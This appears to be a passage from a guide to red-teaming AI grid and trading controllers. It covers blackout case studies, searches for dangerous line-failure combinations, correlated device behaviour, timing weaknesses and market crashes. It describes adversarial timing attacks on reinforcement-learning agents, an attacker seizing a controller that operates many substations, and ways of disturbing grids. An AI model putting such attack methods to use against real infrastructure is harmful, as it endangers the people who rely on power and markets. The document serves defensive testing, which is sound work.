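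The automatic defence plans worked as designed but still failed. They disconnect customers when frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But high voltage had caused this shortage, and disconnecting customers can raise voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. In the panel's simulations, adding more spinning generators to slow the fall in frequency would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe either.

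The balance of blame is disputed. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts more weight on the operator's voltage control. It counts over a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning and notes that rapid switching can outpace software that updates its advice every five or ten minutes. But Iberdrola and Endesa, whose power stations were part of the inquiry, paid for the review and supplied some of its data.

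The Iberian blackout shows people who test AI controllers what their simulators need to contain, although it was not an AI failure. ENTSO-E's tree of causes contains no AI system, and the chair of its board said in October 2025 that nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

Red teams first need to model voltage. An adversary that measures danger by the load on the most heavily loaded line would have steered away from the Iberian blackout, because light loading was part of the cause. The L2RPN rules disconnect overloaded lines but not generators exposed to high voltage, so an agent trained on them never encounters this kind of cascade. Iberia may not be an isolated case, since ENTSO-E has also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage, according to Balkan Green Energy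 News.

The tests also need to vary protection settings. A simulator that assumes every plant stays connected as long as the rules require will be safer than the real grid. The team can instead draw settings from plant records or let the adversary choose them within a plausible range. The tests also need to reflect what the controller can measure. The main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal European range, when the first transformer disconnected, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The protection that disconnected it measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, so a controller that could see only the main grid would have had little warning.

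Tests should also begin with a problem the controller can solve, then examine the state of the grid after the controller has solved it. The Spanish and French operators solved such a problem about ten minutes before the grid collapsed. Only 22 seconds separated the first large disconnection from the loss of synchronism, so a simulator that advances in five-minute steps would skip the whole cascade. A human asked to approve an AI system's proposal would barely have had time to read it. Any measure that could have saved the grid had to be in place beforehand or act automatically.

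### Finding damaging combinations without trying them all

A team that knows what kind of cascade it fears still has to find what could start one. Margaret Eppstein and Paul Hines adapted an algorithm called random chemistry to this problem. The name comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who had suggested finding a small set of reacting molecules in a very large mixture by testing random halves of it, as *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests* (2019) recounts. On a grid, the algorithm works roughly like this:

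1. Disconnect a large random set of lines in the simulator, and try new sets until one causes a blackout.
2. Pick a random subset, for example half of those lines, and simulate the loss of that subset alone.
3. If the grid still blacks out, keep the subset and shrink it again. If not, return to the previous set and try a different subset.
4. When only a few lines remain, remove them one at a time until every remaining line is necessary for the blackout.

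Suppose the first set has 64 lines and one pair of them is responsible. A random half contains both lines about a quarter of the time, so each halving takes four to six attempts on average. Getting from 64 lines to the pair takes about 23 simulations on average. Doubling the first set adds only about four more, because it adds one halving.

Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, tried this on a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers, or about 4.2 million pairs. They first adjusted the grid to meet the N-1 criterion, so no single loss would overload another line. Even so, 540 pairs each caused a large blackout, defined as one that cut off at least 5 per cent of demand. Testing pairs at random would find one of these about every 7,800 simulations.

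The researchers also estimated how many dangerous sets the search had yet to find. As it continues, it returns more and more sets it has already seen. If it were equally likely to find each of $N$ dangerous sets, the expected number of different ones after $i$ successful searches would be

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{i}\right)$$

If a search were equally likely to find any of 540 dangerous pairs, 540 successful searches would return about 341 different ones, so a team that counts 341 could infer the total. The real search finds some sets more readily than others, so the researchers fitted a more flexible curve. In three separate runs, their estimate settled at 540, the number they confirmed by checking every pair. The estimate for triples was approaching 64,000, but checking every triple would take about four billion simulations.

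This partly addresses the problem of missed failures by estimating how many there are, but it cannot count sets that the search has almost no chance of reaching.

From the list of dangerous sets, the team can estimate the total risk. For sets of $k$ lines,

$$\hat{R}_k = \frac{\hat{m}_k}{u_k}\sum_{d} S(d)\prod_{i \in d} p_i$$

where $S(d)$ is the size of the blackout that set $d$ causes, $p_i$ the probability that line $i$ fails, $u_k$ the number of different sets found and $\hat{m}_k$ the estimated total number. If the search has found 270 of an estimated 540 pairs, for example, the formula doubles their combined risk. Rezaei and colleagues got their answer at least 100 times faster than with plain Monte Carlo simulation and found no measurable bias. They also found that halving the failure probability of just three lines would reduce the Polish model's cascade risk by a third.

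The risk sometimes fell as demand rose, contrary to the simple picture of three parallel lines, so total demand is a poor guide to which hours a team should test. The formula treats line failures as independent, which makes its risk estimate unhelpful in a storm or under attack, though the list of dangerous sets is still useful.

The Polish model had no AI controller. A red team could run one inside each simulation, but shrinking works best when losing fewer lines is never worse than losing more. This was a reasonable approximation in the Polish model, where assuming that a third lost line leaves the size of a blackout unchanged made the estimated risk from triples only 2.5 per cent too high. A learned controller, however, might handle the loss of three lines well but the loss of just two of them badly. An LLM agent might also pass a test once and fail it the next time, so the search could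 discard a dangerous subset after one lucky run. The team would have to repeat each test, which would offset some of the computation that shrinking saves.

Users of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Squirrel algorithm choose an outcome, such as the loss of 500 megawatts of demand, and the program lists failures that could lead to it, whatever their cause. LLNL's *Power Grid Security* reports that Squirrel found 730 critical failures in a small model, and that one relay was involved in about half of them. Model size is still a serious limit, because a grid with 46 lines that can each be on or off has about 70 trillion configurations. The researchers' goal was a model with 10,000 lines.

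A relay that appears in half of 730 failures is an obvious place to spend money, though the count does not show how likely any of those failures is. For a deliberate attack, the effort required matters too. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) defines a system's resilience to an attack as the minimum effort an adversary needs to make it succeed, and suggests the number of changes required as a simple measure of that effort. By that measure, the Polish model had a resilience of two.

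### Why cascade models disagree

All these searches depend on a simulator to predict what happens after the first failures, and different simulators often give different predictions. The simplest simulators treat the grid as a network of points and links and leave out how electricity flows. Others calculate flows using the direct-current approximation, which is fast and captures overloads but assumes that voltage stays normal everywhere. Full alternating-current models include voltage. Dynamic models also simulate the motion of generators and the timing of relays over time.

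In *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014), Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues compared their dynamic model, COSMIC, with a direct-current model. The two tended to agree on the early stages of a cascade but differed substantially later. This makes sense because each failure changes the conditions for the next. If one model disconnects a line that the other leaves in service, they simulate different grids from then on.

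*Comparing Different Models for Investigating Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2017) found a similar pattern on a small network. Three models gave nearly the same flows at the first step, but at the second, the pure network model diverged from the other two, which stayed close together. All three ended with no power on any line, so comparing only the final outcomes would have hidden the disagreement. Blackout size is also hard to estimate on larger grids. When *Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids* (2021) compared COSMIC with several established models on a standard 73-bus test system, the models disagreed most about the frequency of medium and large blackouts, which account for much of the expected loss.

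Some of the disagreement comes from assumptions about what customers have plugged in, which can affect whether a simulated area blacks out. When voltage falls, a simple heater draws less power, which eases the strain on the grid. Many electronic devices draw more current to keep their power constant, which adds to the strain. Song and colleagues simulated the loss of two lines on a nine-bus grid under different assumptions about how customers respond. Under two of these assumptions, including constant power, the calculation for part of the grid found no solution, and COSMIC marked that area as blacked out. Such numerical failures were much less common when customers were modelled as simple heaters.

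Detailed models can miss cascades too. COSMIC includes five kinds of relay, more than most models of its time, but none disconnects a generator when its voltage is too high, so the version described in 2014 could not have reproduced the Iberian cascade. Detailed models are also slow and need accurate data on every machine and relay. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) notes that grid data always contain some errors and that researchers therefore need to check simulators against real blackouts.

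A red team can trust findings about the first few steps of a cascade more than findings about its final size. If a controller's switching decision overloads two lines in every available model, the controller has made a mistake, however the cascade would have ended. The team should be much less confident in a claim that the same decision would black out 40 per cent of the country. Replaying the worst cases in a more detailed simulator will expose some false alarms, but it will not find cascades that the faster model used for the search could not represent.

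### When many devices do the same thing

The N-1 criterion assumes that components mostly fail separately, but devices with the same settings may all respond to one event at the same moment. In a group of 100 data centres, for example, each might have a 1 per cent chance of disconnecting when a distant fault disturbs the voltage. If they respond independently, the chance that ten or more disconnect together is less than one in ten million. If they all use the same threshold, there is a one in a hundred chance that all 100 disconnect together. The average number of disconnections is one in both cases, so the average does not show the difference in risk.

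This happened in Virginia on the evening of 10 July 2024, when a piece of lightning protection failed on a 230-kilovolt line. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes what followed. Because many faults are temporary, automatic equipment is designed to try reconnecting the line. This fault was permanent, so the repeated attempts produced six short faults in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, but nearby data centres switched themselves to backup power, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

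Most of the loss came at the third dip in voltage. Some of the data centres had a control scheme that counted disturbances. After three within a minute, it typically moved the site to backup power until a person reconnected it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts left the grid for hours. The line's reconnection scheme and the counting scheme each followed their settings, but nobody had checked how the two would work together.

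The American Public Power Association reported that NERC compared the event to a large nuclear plant suddenly coming online and warned that current models do not represent such loads accurately. The effects in 2024 were mild. Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back down by switching off equipment that supports it.

A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. According to preliminary findings published by PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, a mechanical failure took a line out of service and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected. This raised the voltage, which led others drawing 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the two figures combined and nearly 4 per cent of its demand at the time.

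The second wave makes this a small cascade, with the same loop as in Spain. Equipment disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, which raised the voltage for everything still connected. In Virginia the loop stopped after one round, and PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. Much of the difference in outcome came from how much reserve each grid had, so a red team should test the same disturbance at several levels of reserve.

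NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) describes cryptocurrency mines that, like data centres, reduced their demand after faults that the grid had cleared normally. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, suggests an explanation in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He says companies copied reference designs from site to site, leaving thousands of protection devices with nearly identical settings. He wants data centres to coordinate their settings with the grid's. American regulators have ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for these loads, but PJM does not expect the rules on staying connected through a disturbance until 2027.

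Learned controllers could create the same kind of correlation. If one developer's model runs home batteries in a hundred towns, every copy may make the same mistake in response to an unusual price or weather forecast, yet tests of each town alone would still pass. The red team needs to run many copies on one simulated grid and give them the same disturbance at once. Trading programs that respond alike to one signal pose a similar danger to markets.

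An attacker could also try to synchronise devices. Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor argued in 2018 that someone who controlled many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, could switch them on or off together and disturb a grid's frequency or overload its lines. In their simulations, some of these changes in demand led to cascading failures.

Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in 2019 that the danger was smaller once the simulation included real grids' protections. In their model, automatic load shedding and relays contained much of the effect. An attack could still force operators to disconnect some customers or split the grid into parts, but a system-wide blackout was hard to cause.

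The July 2026 event gives the reply some support, because a large grid absorbed a sudden drop of nearly 4 per cent in demand. But this happened only once, whereas an attacker could choose the moment and repeat the change. The Iberian defence plans also worked as designed, but they did not stop a type of cascade they were not designed to handle. Existing protections are therefore good evidence of safety against sudden shortages of generation, but much weaker evidence of safety against disturbances that mainly affect voltage.

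### Failures that pass between sectors

A blackout can also disable services that the grid needs to recover, such as the telephone networks that operators use when restarting power stations. Power Magazine reported that after the Iberian collapse, voice communications failed at some generators and local network companies, which slowed the restoration. Rail services, traffic signals and telecommunications also failed across much of the peninsula. The expert panel recommended that operators and key generators have at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public networks.

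Gas and electricity failures can reinforce each other. In Texas in February 2021, cold weather and power cuts shut down gas wells and processing plants, and the gas shortage then stopped more power stations. Some gas facilities had lost power because nobody had registered them as critical customers. Payments depend on electricity and telecommunications, and a payment failure can make it harder to buy fuel for backup generators.

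Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published the best-known theory of such loops in *Nature* in 2010, motivated by a 2003 blackout in Italy. They modelled two networks in which each point depends on a partner in the other. If a point fails, its partner fails too, and so does any point cut off from the main body of its own network. Failures can then pass back and forth until little is left. A single random network with an average of four links per point keeps a large connected part until about 75 per cent of its points are gone, whereas two such networks that fully depend on each other collapse abruptly after the loss of about 39 per cent.

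Critics of this theory object that a substation usually keeps delivering power when it loses its data link, although nobody can control it remotely. The link also helps operators stop a cascade, which the theory leaves out. In a 2017 paper, Mert Korkali, Paul Hines and colleagues compared the theory with models that include power flows and control. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling between power and communications made the system less vulnerable.

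Both sides can be right about different connections. If losing a data link only removes some information, more links are likely to help. If losing gas pressure shuts down a power station, the dependence is close to what Buldyrev and colleagues assumed. For an AI controller, the effect depends on what it does when its data stop arriving. A controller that holds the last safe setting resembles the critics' substation, while one that keeps acting on old readings could turn a telephone fault into a grid fault. A team can test this by cutting communications in the simulator, but the simulation may have to cover several hours. Although a grid can collapse in seconds, backup batteries at telephone masts may run for hours before the second failure begins.

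### What a 100-billion-dollar attack would require

The size of a plausible attack matters when a red team decides which scenarios to work on. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimated that causing $100 billion of economic damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

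That is 700 million person-days without power, or about 143 dollars of damage for each. The Iberian blackout caused at most about 33 million person-days, assuming all 50 million people were without power for 16 hours, as the worst-affected parts of Spain were. The attack would therefore need to cause about 20 times as many person-days without power. Duration accounts for most of the difference. An attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, or start a cascade and then keep operators from restoring the grid.

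GovAI examined both routes and found no single technical step that blocks them. It thinks the limiting factor is the capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. It argues that AI able to give less skilled groups this capacity would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. Powerful states may already have it, but the prospect of retaliation restrains them outside open conflict. GovAI therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly precautions designed around it. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage appear qualitatively easier and may make more useful thresholds.

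The estimate is about AI helping attackers, but it also matters for how utilities install AI controllers. If the hard part of an attack is reaching hundreds of separate targets, a single controller that operates hundreds of substations, or one supplier's update that reaches them all, could make an attack easier. A red team can measure this risk by assuming that an attacker has taken over the controller and counting the equipment the attacker could switch without being stopped by a second system or a person.

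## How do red teams look for weaknesses of timing?

In Virginia in 2024, many data centres left the grid because three brief dips in voltage came within a minute. The same dips spread over an hour would probably have had little effect. A system has a weakness of timing when events that are harmless at one moment cause a failure at another. Such weaknesses fall into five kinds:

- delay in the control loop, so that corrections arrive too late;
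- stale or wrongly time-stamped data;
- events that a program processes in the wrong order;
- many controllers acting at the same instant;
- a disturbance placed at the worst moment.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Suppose a controller measures an error $x$, such as the gap between the grid's frequency and 50 hertz, and corrects it at a rate $K$. If each correction takes effect after a delay $d$, then

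$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -K\,x(t-d)$$

Without a delay, the error dies away smoothly. A delay makes the controller respond to an old reading, so it keeps pushing after the error has gone. This becomes dangerous at the shortest delay for which the equation allows a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, $x = \cos(\omega t)$. That delay satisfies $Kd = \pi/2$. Swings shrink if the delay is shorter and grow if it is longer.

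With $K = 2$ per second, the limit on delay is about 0.79 seconds. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, each upward peak is about 45 per cent higher than the last, so a swing of 0.01 hertz reaches 0.1 hertz in about 21 seconds. The controller's corrections cause all of this growth. A controller with $K = 1$ could tolerate a delay of up to about 1.57 seconds, but it would correct errors more slowly.

Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse. If the training simulator delivers readings and commands instantly, strong corrections earn a high reward, and training never reveals the harm they can do when signals are delayed. A learned controller also has no single $K$. It may respond gently to small errors and strongly to large ones, so a delay that is safe on a calm day could be unsafe after a power station fails.

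The delay that a grid can tolerate varies widely between simulations. In *Impact of DER Communication Delay in AGC* (2021), 760 small generators supplied a fifth of the demand on a 39-bus test grid and helped restore the frequency after a larger generator failed. The grid remained stable with a delay of 3 seconds but became unstable at 4. In *Primary frequency regulation with load-side participation* (2016), which adjusts customers' demand instead, a delay of only 0.05 seconds destabilised one control scheme but not another. *Bridging between Load-Flow and Kuramoto-like Power Grid Models* (2018) found that one way of controlling energy storage could be worse than no control if it acted late.

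Red teams need to test a range of delays, not only the longest one expected. A simulated system in *Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability* (2025) became unstable at some delays and stable again at 1 second, so a team that tested only 1 second would have missed the problem. Teams also need to run the test rather than rely on calculation, because a calculated limit can be too high. For one way of controlling voltage with solar panels, *An LMI Based Stability Margin Analysis for Active PV Power Control* (2018) calculated a delay limit of 0.156 seconds, but the limit in simulation was 0.144 seconds.

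Developers can also train a controller to handle delays. In *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to damp oscillations across a grid. They lowered its average penalty during training and limited how much that penalty could vary. They report better worst-case performance under large delays.

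In markets, delay usually causes financial losses rather than instability. When news changes the value of a share, market makers hurry to cancel their old quotes before faster traders can accept them. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill found that these races happened about once a minute for each large share on the London Stock Exchange, and most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

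### Old data that looks current

A frozen reading can mislead a controller for days, whereas a delayed one eventually arrives. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) describes how a communication link failed at 13:25 on 9 January 2019, freezing the readings from four lines between Germany and Austria at a total of 723 megawatts of exports. The equipment sent a new value only when the flow changed, so a dead link looked the same as a steady flow.

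The wind then dropped, and Germany began to import up to 330 megawatts over the same lines. The automatic controller still counted 723 megawatts of exports. It calculated a nonexistent surplus of up to about 1,000 megawatts and reduced generation to remove it. The resulting shortage kept the frequency across continental Europe about 0.03 hertz too low on average.

The controller had a backup input, but both inputs came from the same frozen reading, so they matched when staff checked them. Staff then compared line flows with neighbouring operators by telephone, and those matched too because they came from other meters that worked. Staff found the fault after 44 hours.

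To test whether an AI system notices outdated readings, a red team needs to freeze both a reading and its backup, then let the true value drift away slowly, since a sudden jump is easier to notice. A test that leaves the backup working would miss a failure that occurs only when both are frozen.

Wrong time stamps can do similar damage. Some controllers compare the phase of the alternating current at distant points, which requires very accurate clocks. On a 50-hertz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 18 degrees, which could make a lightly loaded line look heavily loaded. Markets also depend on timely data. During the flash crash of May 2010, some firms stopped trading because of doubts about late prices.

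### Events in the wrong order

A race condition is a programming fault in which the result depends on which of two processes reaches the data first. One such fault contributed to the 14 August 2003 blackout, which affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes an alarm failure at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. The rest of the system still collected valid readings, but nothing warned the operators that the alarms had stopped. At 14:41 the main server failed, and a backup took over the stalled alarm program, then failed 13 minutes later. Charts in the control room kept scrolling but showed flat lines.

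Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 but did not check with the operators that the alarms worked. The alarms were still frozen. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines touched trees and disconnected. Neighbouring control rooms had telephoned with warnings, but the operators discounted them because their own screens showed no problem.

The report describes the fault only as a stall, but the supplier, GE Energy, explained it in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Two processes had gained permission to write to the same data at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. GE Energy's engineers reproduced the fault by adding delays to the program while they fed it alarms.

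The company told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without this fault. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of one failure per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the software and together ran it for roughly 900,000 hours a year, so the record could not rule out nearly one failure a year among them.

Engineers could have injected the delays before the blackout, as they did after it. Stretching a one-millisecond window to one second makes a random event a thousand times more likely to fall within it, much as importance sampling makes rare conditions common. A GE Energy manager doubted that more testing would have revealed the fault, but he may be right only about more testing of the same kind.

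Software was only one cause of the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, including poor control of trees near the lines. But working alarms would have given the operators a chance to act.

An LLM agent could make a similar mistake with text messages. If it receives the message that a line is back in service before the message that the line failed, it may treat a working line as out of service. A well-known timing failure in markets occurred on Facebook's first day of trading on Nasdaq in May 2012. The exchange's software recalculated the opening price whenever someone cancelled an order during the calculation, and new cancellations kept arriving before it could finish.

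### Many controllers acting at once

The Virginia data centres responded together to a shared fault, but a shared clock can also synchronise equipment when nothing is wrong. In Europe, generators sell power in fixed blocks of time and change their output when a new block begins, while customers' demand changes gradually. For years most blocks lasted an hour, so many generators changed output on the hour, and the grid's frequency jumped or dipped until other controls corrected it.

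ENTSO-E's *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019) explains that these deviations use up reserves meant for unforeseen events. On 10 January 2019, the frequency drop at 21:00 added to the shortage from the frozen readings. Two minutes later the frequency reached 49.808 hertz, the largest deviation since 2006. Almost all the fastest reserves were already in use, so another large disturbance could have left customers without power.

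In October 2025, Europe's day-ahead market switched from hourly to quarter-hourly blocks, which split each large hourly step into several smaller ones. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. The time the frequency spent at least 0.075 hertz from normal fell from 5.7 hours to 2.3, and the number of hours with a peak deviation above 0.1 hertz fell from 62 to 39.

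The comparison covers only one quarter before the change and one after, and Böttcher and colleagues note that these figures can vary a lot from year to year. But the quarter before was unusually bad, so gradual improvement is an unlikely explanation. The quarter-hourly pattern grew stronger, as expected. A dip at 22:00 remained, possibly because wind turbines slow down then to comply with night-time noise limits.

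These frequency deviations are more a routine burden than an emergency. Continental Europe met its frequency quality target in both 2024 and 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *ALFC report 2025*. The deviations matter to a red team because they are predictable, so an adversary can time an attack to coincide with one.

Smaller devices can also act in unison. Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, found a one-minute rhythm in the frequency of grids on several continents. They traced it to backup batteries that test themselves every minute, many of them apparently synchronised by internet time. On the researchers' own campus, the rhythm appeared only at transformers that served such batteries, though this doesn't rule out other causes elsewhere. In the Nordic grid, the swing regularly exceeds 0.01 hertz, which is enough to activate reserves.

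Spreading the tests out would largely remove the effect. Suppose 10,000 batteries each draw one kilowatt for one second every minute. If they all start together, demand jumps by 10 megawatts. If each picks a random second, their combined draw in any given second is about 167 kilowatts, give or take 13. AI controllers that make a decision at the start of every minute could cause the same problem, and the same remedy would help.

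### A disturbance at the worst moment

An adversary that can interfere only briefly should wait until it matters. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed this early on with agents trained to play five Atari video games. In Pong, a slightly altered image has no effect while the ball is far from the agent's paddle, but can make the agent miss when the ball is close. The adversary chose its moments by calculating

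$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(s_t,a) - \min_a \pi(s_t,a)$$

where $\pi(s_t,a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s_t$. It attacked only when $c$ reached a threshold, meaning that the agent strongly preferred one action to another. On average, attacking a quarter of the time steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them.

This rule may work less well on a grid, where an agent can strongly prefer to do nothing on calm days, even though little is at stake. The rule also requires the agent's action probabilities, which a red team may not have. A red team with a simulator can directly measure the damage an attack does at each moment.

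Most experiments on grid agents have set the time of attack by a rule, such as the fixed minimum interval that Pan and colleagues used. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains that the organisers of the 2021 competition drew the attack times at random, about one a day on average, and gave every entrant the same ones. The opponent in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) disconnected a line at every step. An exception is the learned adversary that Tjhay and colleagues used to falsify readings, but they did not measure the effect of timing alone.

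An attacker gains more from timing a brief disturbance, such as a false reading, than a long one. Suppose a grid cannot survive the loss of a certain line during one 20-minute period each day. If the line failed momentarily at a random time each day, the failure would fall in that period about once every 72 days, whereas an attacker who knows the period needs only one attempt. If each failure lasted four hours, it would overlap the period on 18 per cent of days even without deliberate timing.

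Market closing prices offer a similar opportunity. In 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the trading firm Athena Capital Research of using bursts of orders in the last two seconds of the trading day to move closing prices. Athena settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### How a test varies time

The team needs a simulator with its own clock and no connection to real equipment. The team places a small program between the simulator and the controller to hold, copy, relabel or reorder messages.

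| Test | What the team changes | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Injected latency | How long readings and commands take to arrive | Growing swings, or commands that no longer suit the grid |
| Replayed readings | Old values replace new ones, on main and backup channels | A controller that treats old values as current |
| Clock error | One device's clock runs ahead or behind | Responses to differences that exist only between clocks |
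| Reordered messages | Messages arrive late, twice or in a different order | A wrong picture of which equipment is in service |
| Sweep over the moment | The same disturbance starts at different times | Blackouts at some starting times and not others |

Delays should vary during a run, because real networks do not delay every message equally. *Distributed Automatic Generation Control subject to Ramp-Rate-Limits* (2025) gave each link between generators its own random, changing delay of up to 16 time steps. The control method still worked, though it took longer to settle. The range of delays also matters. *Protecting the Future Grid* (2023) used random delays of up to 10 milliseconds to test a defence in which electric vehicles counter attacks on electricity demand. The defence cut the largest frequency deviation by 98.4 per cent, but that result does not show how it would perform with a delay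 of half a second.

For the sweep, the team restarts one saved simulation many times, changing only the moment of disturbance. Testing a disturbance at every second of a day would take 86,400 runs. Testing one every five minutes takes 288, but has only about a 7 per cent chance of hitting a dangerous period that lasts 20 seconds. The team can add runs around known events, such as the change of the hour, and around any moment when the grid came close to failure.

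The red team should also combine tests, since the January 2019 deviation required both frozen readings and an hour change. To test for synchronised action, the team can run many copies of the controller on one clock, then give each copy a random time offset and compare the results.

To find weaknesses of timing, red teams need a simulator that keeps running while the controller computes. Grid2Op normally waits for the agent's answer before it advances, so the grid is in the same state whether the answer is slow or fast. This hides a weakness of LLM agents, which took 40 to 90 seconds per response in two of the experiments described earlier, too slow to act during a collapse like Iberia's.

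Response times also vary. If 1 per cent of an agent's answers take more than a minute, a series of 20 decisions has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one that slow. Slow answers may be more common in an emergency, because the agent has more alarms to read and other customers may be using the same rented model. The team should measure response times during simulated emergencies and report the slowest as well as the average.

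### Machine speed and human approval

Human approval also adds a delay to the control loop. If a person takes three minutes to approve each correction, the simple equation limits $K$ to about 0.009 per second, so the controller could remove less than 1 per cent of the error each second without causing growing swings. Even when a problem develops slowly enough for human approval, each proposal should have an expiry time, and software should recheck it against the current state of the grid before carrying it out.

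The January 2019 event shows how far apart these speeds are. When the frequency reached its lowest point, an automatic scheme in France disconnected 1,250 megawatts of industrial demand within five seconds. An operator in Germany disconnected another 124 megawatts by hand four minutes later, when the frequency was already recovering. People were more useful while the problem was building up. According to ENTSO-E, Serbian operators had noticed the low frequency and kept running a 300-megawatt generating unit they had planned to disconnect.

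Exchanges can halt trading to give people time to respond, but operators can't pause a power grid. Designers can instead add fallback control, a simple automatic rule that takes over when the AI controller fails to respond in time. It might hold the last safe setting or return control to conventional software. The fallback must take over before the delay becomes dangerous. With $K = 2$, waiting a full second would let the swings grow. *An LMI Based Stability Margin Analysis for Active PV Power Control* suggests using the calculated delay limit to decide how long to tolerate a communication fault. In its own example, that limit would have been slightly too long.

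Using a timer to trigger fallback control does not help when the AI controller sends the wrong command on time. In January 2019 the controller kept sending commands as usual, so a timer would have detected nothing. To catch such an error, the fallback needs its own measurements and a way to check how old they are. It also needs separate software, because a backup that copies the main system's state can copy the fault too, as FirstEnergy's server did.

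The fallback may also take over too late. If the AI controller has already used up the grid's spare capacity, the fallback's simple rules may not be able to stabilize the grid. And if the same fallback runs at hundreds of sites, one communication fault could trigger all of them at once. A red team should therefore test the handover under both calm and strained conditions, and with many copies switching simultaneously.

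## How are AI trading agents tested for crashes, herding and manipulation?

Two failures of older trading software, neither involving a learned controller, set a minimum standard for any test of AI trading agents. Both were so fast and expensive that they led to changes in US market rules.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, jointly reported that September that a mutual fund company had begun selling 75,000 E-Mini futures at 14:32 New York time. These contracts follow the S&P 500 index, and the sale was worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The company used an algorithm that targeted sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

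Fast trading firms bought the first contracts and began reselling them at 14:41. Few other buyers appeared, so the firms traded the same contracts among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The selling algorithm used volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, so this trading made it overestimate demand. If others trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, a 9 per cent target means selling about 900 in the next. If those same contracts change hands ten times in that minute, volume reaches 100,000 and the target rises to 9,000, although no new buyer has arrived.

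At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose, even though the algorithm kept selling until about 14:51. The circuit breakers for the whole share market were not triggered, because the first threshold was then a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell by about 9 per cent at most. Many individual shares had no trading pause of their own. As market makers withdrew, some orders traded at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to be used, at prices as low as one cent and as high as 100,000 dollars. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

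The cause is still in dispute. CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9 per cent of volume while they were in the market. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who studied the trading records, concluded that the fast firms worsened the crash but did not start it. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He pleaded guilty the next year. But he had switched off his program about a minute before the steepest fall, and he had used similar tactics on many days without a crash. A red team that adds one large seller or one spoofer to a calm simulated market may therefore find nothing, because the crash also depended on nervous traders and weak demand.

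Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting that turned on the new code also turned on this old function. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter that tracked how much had been filled, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made them run the old function too.

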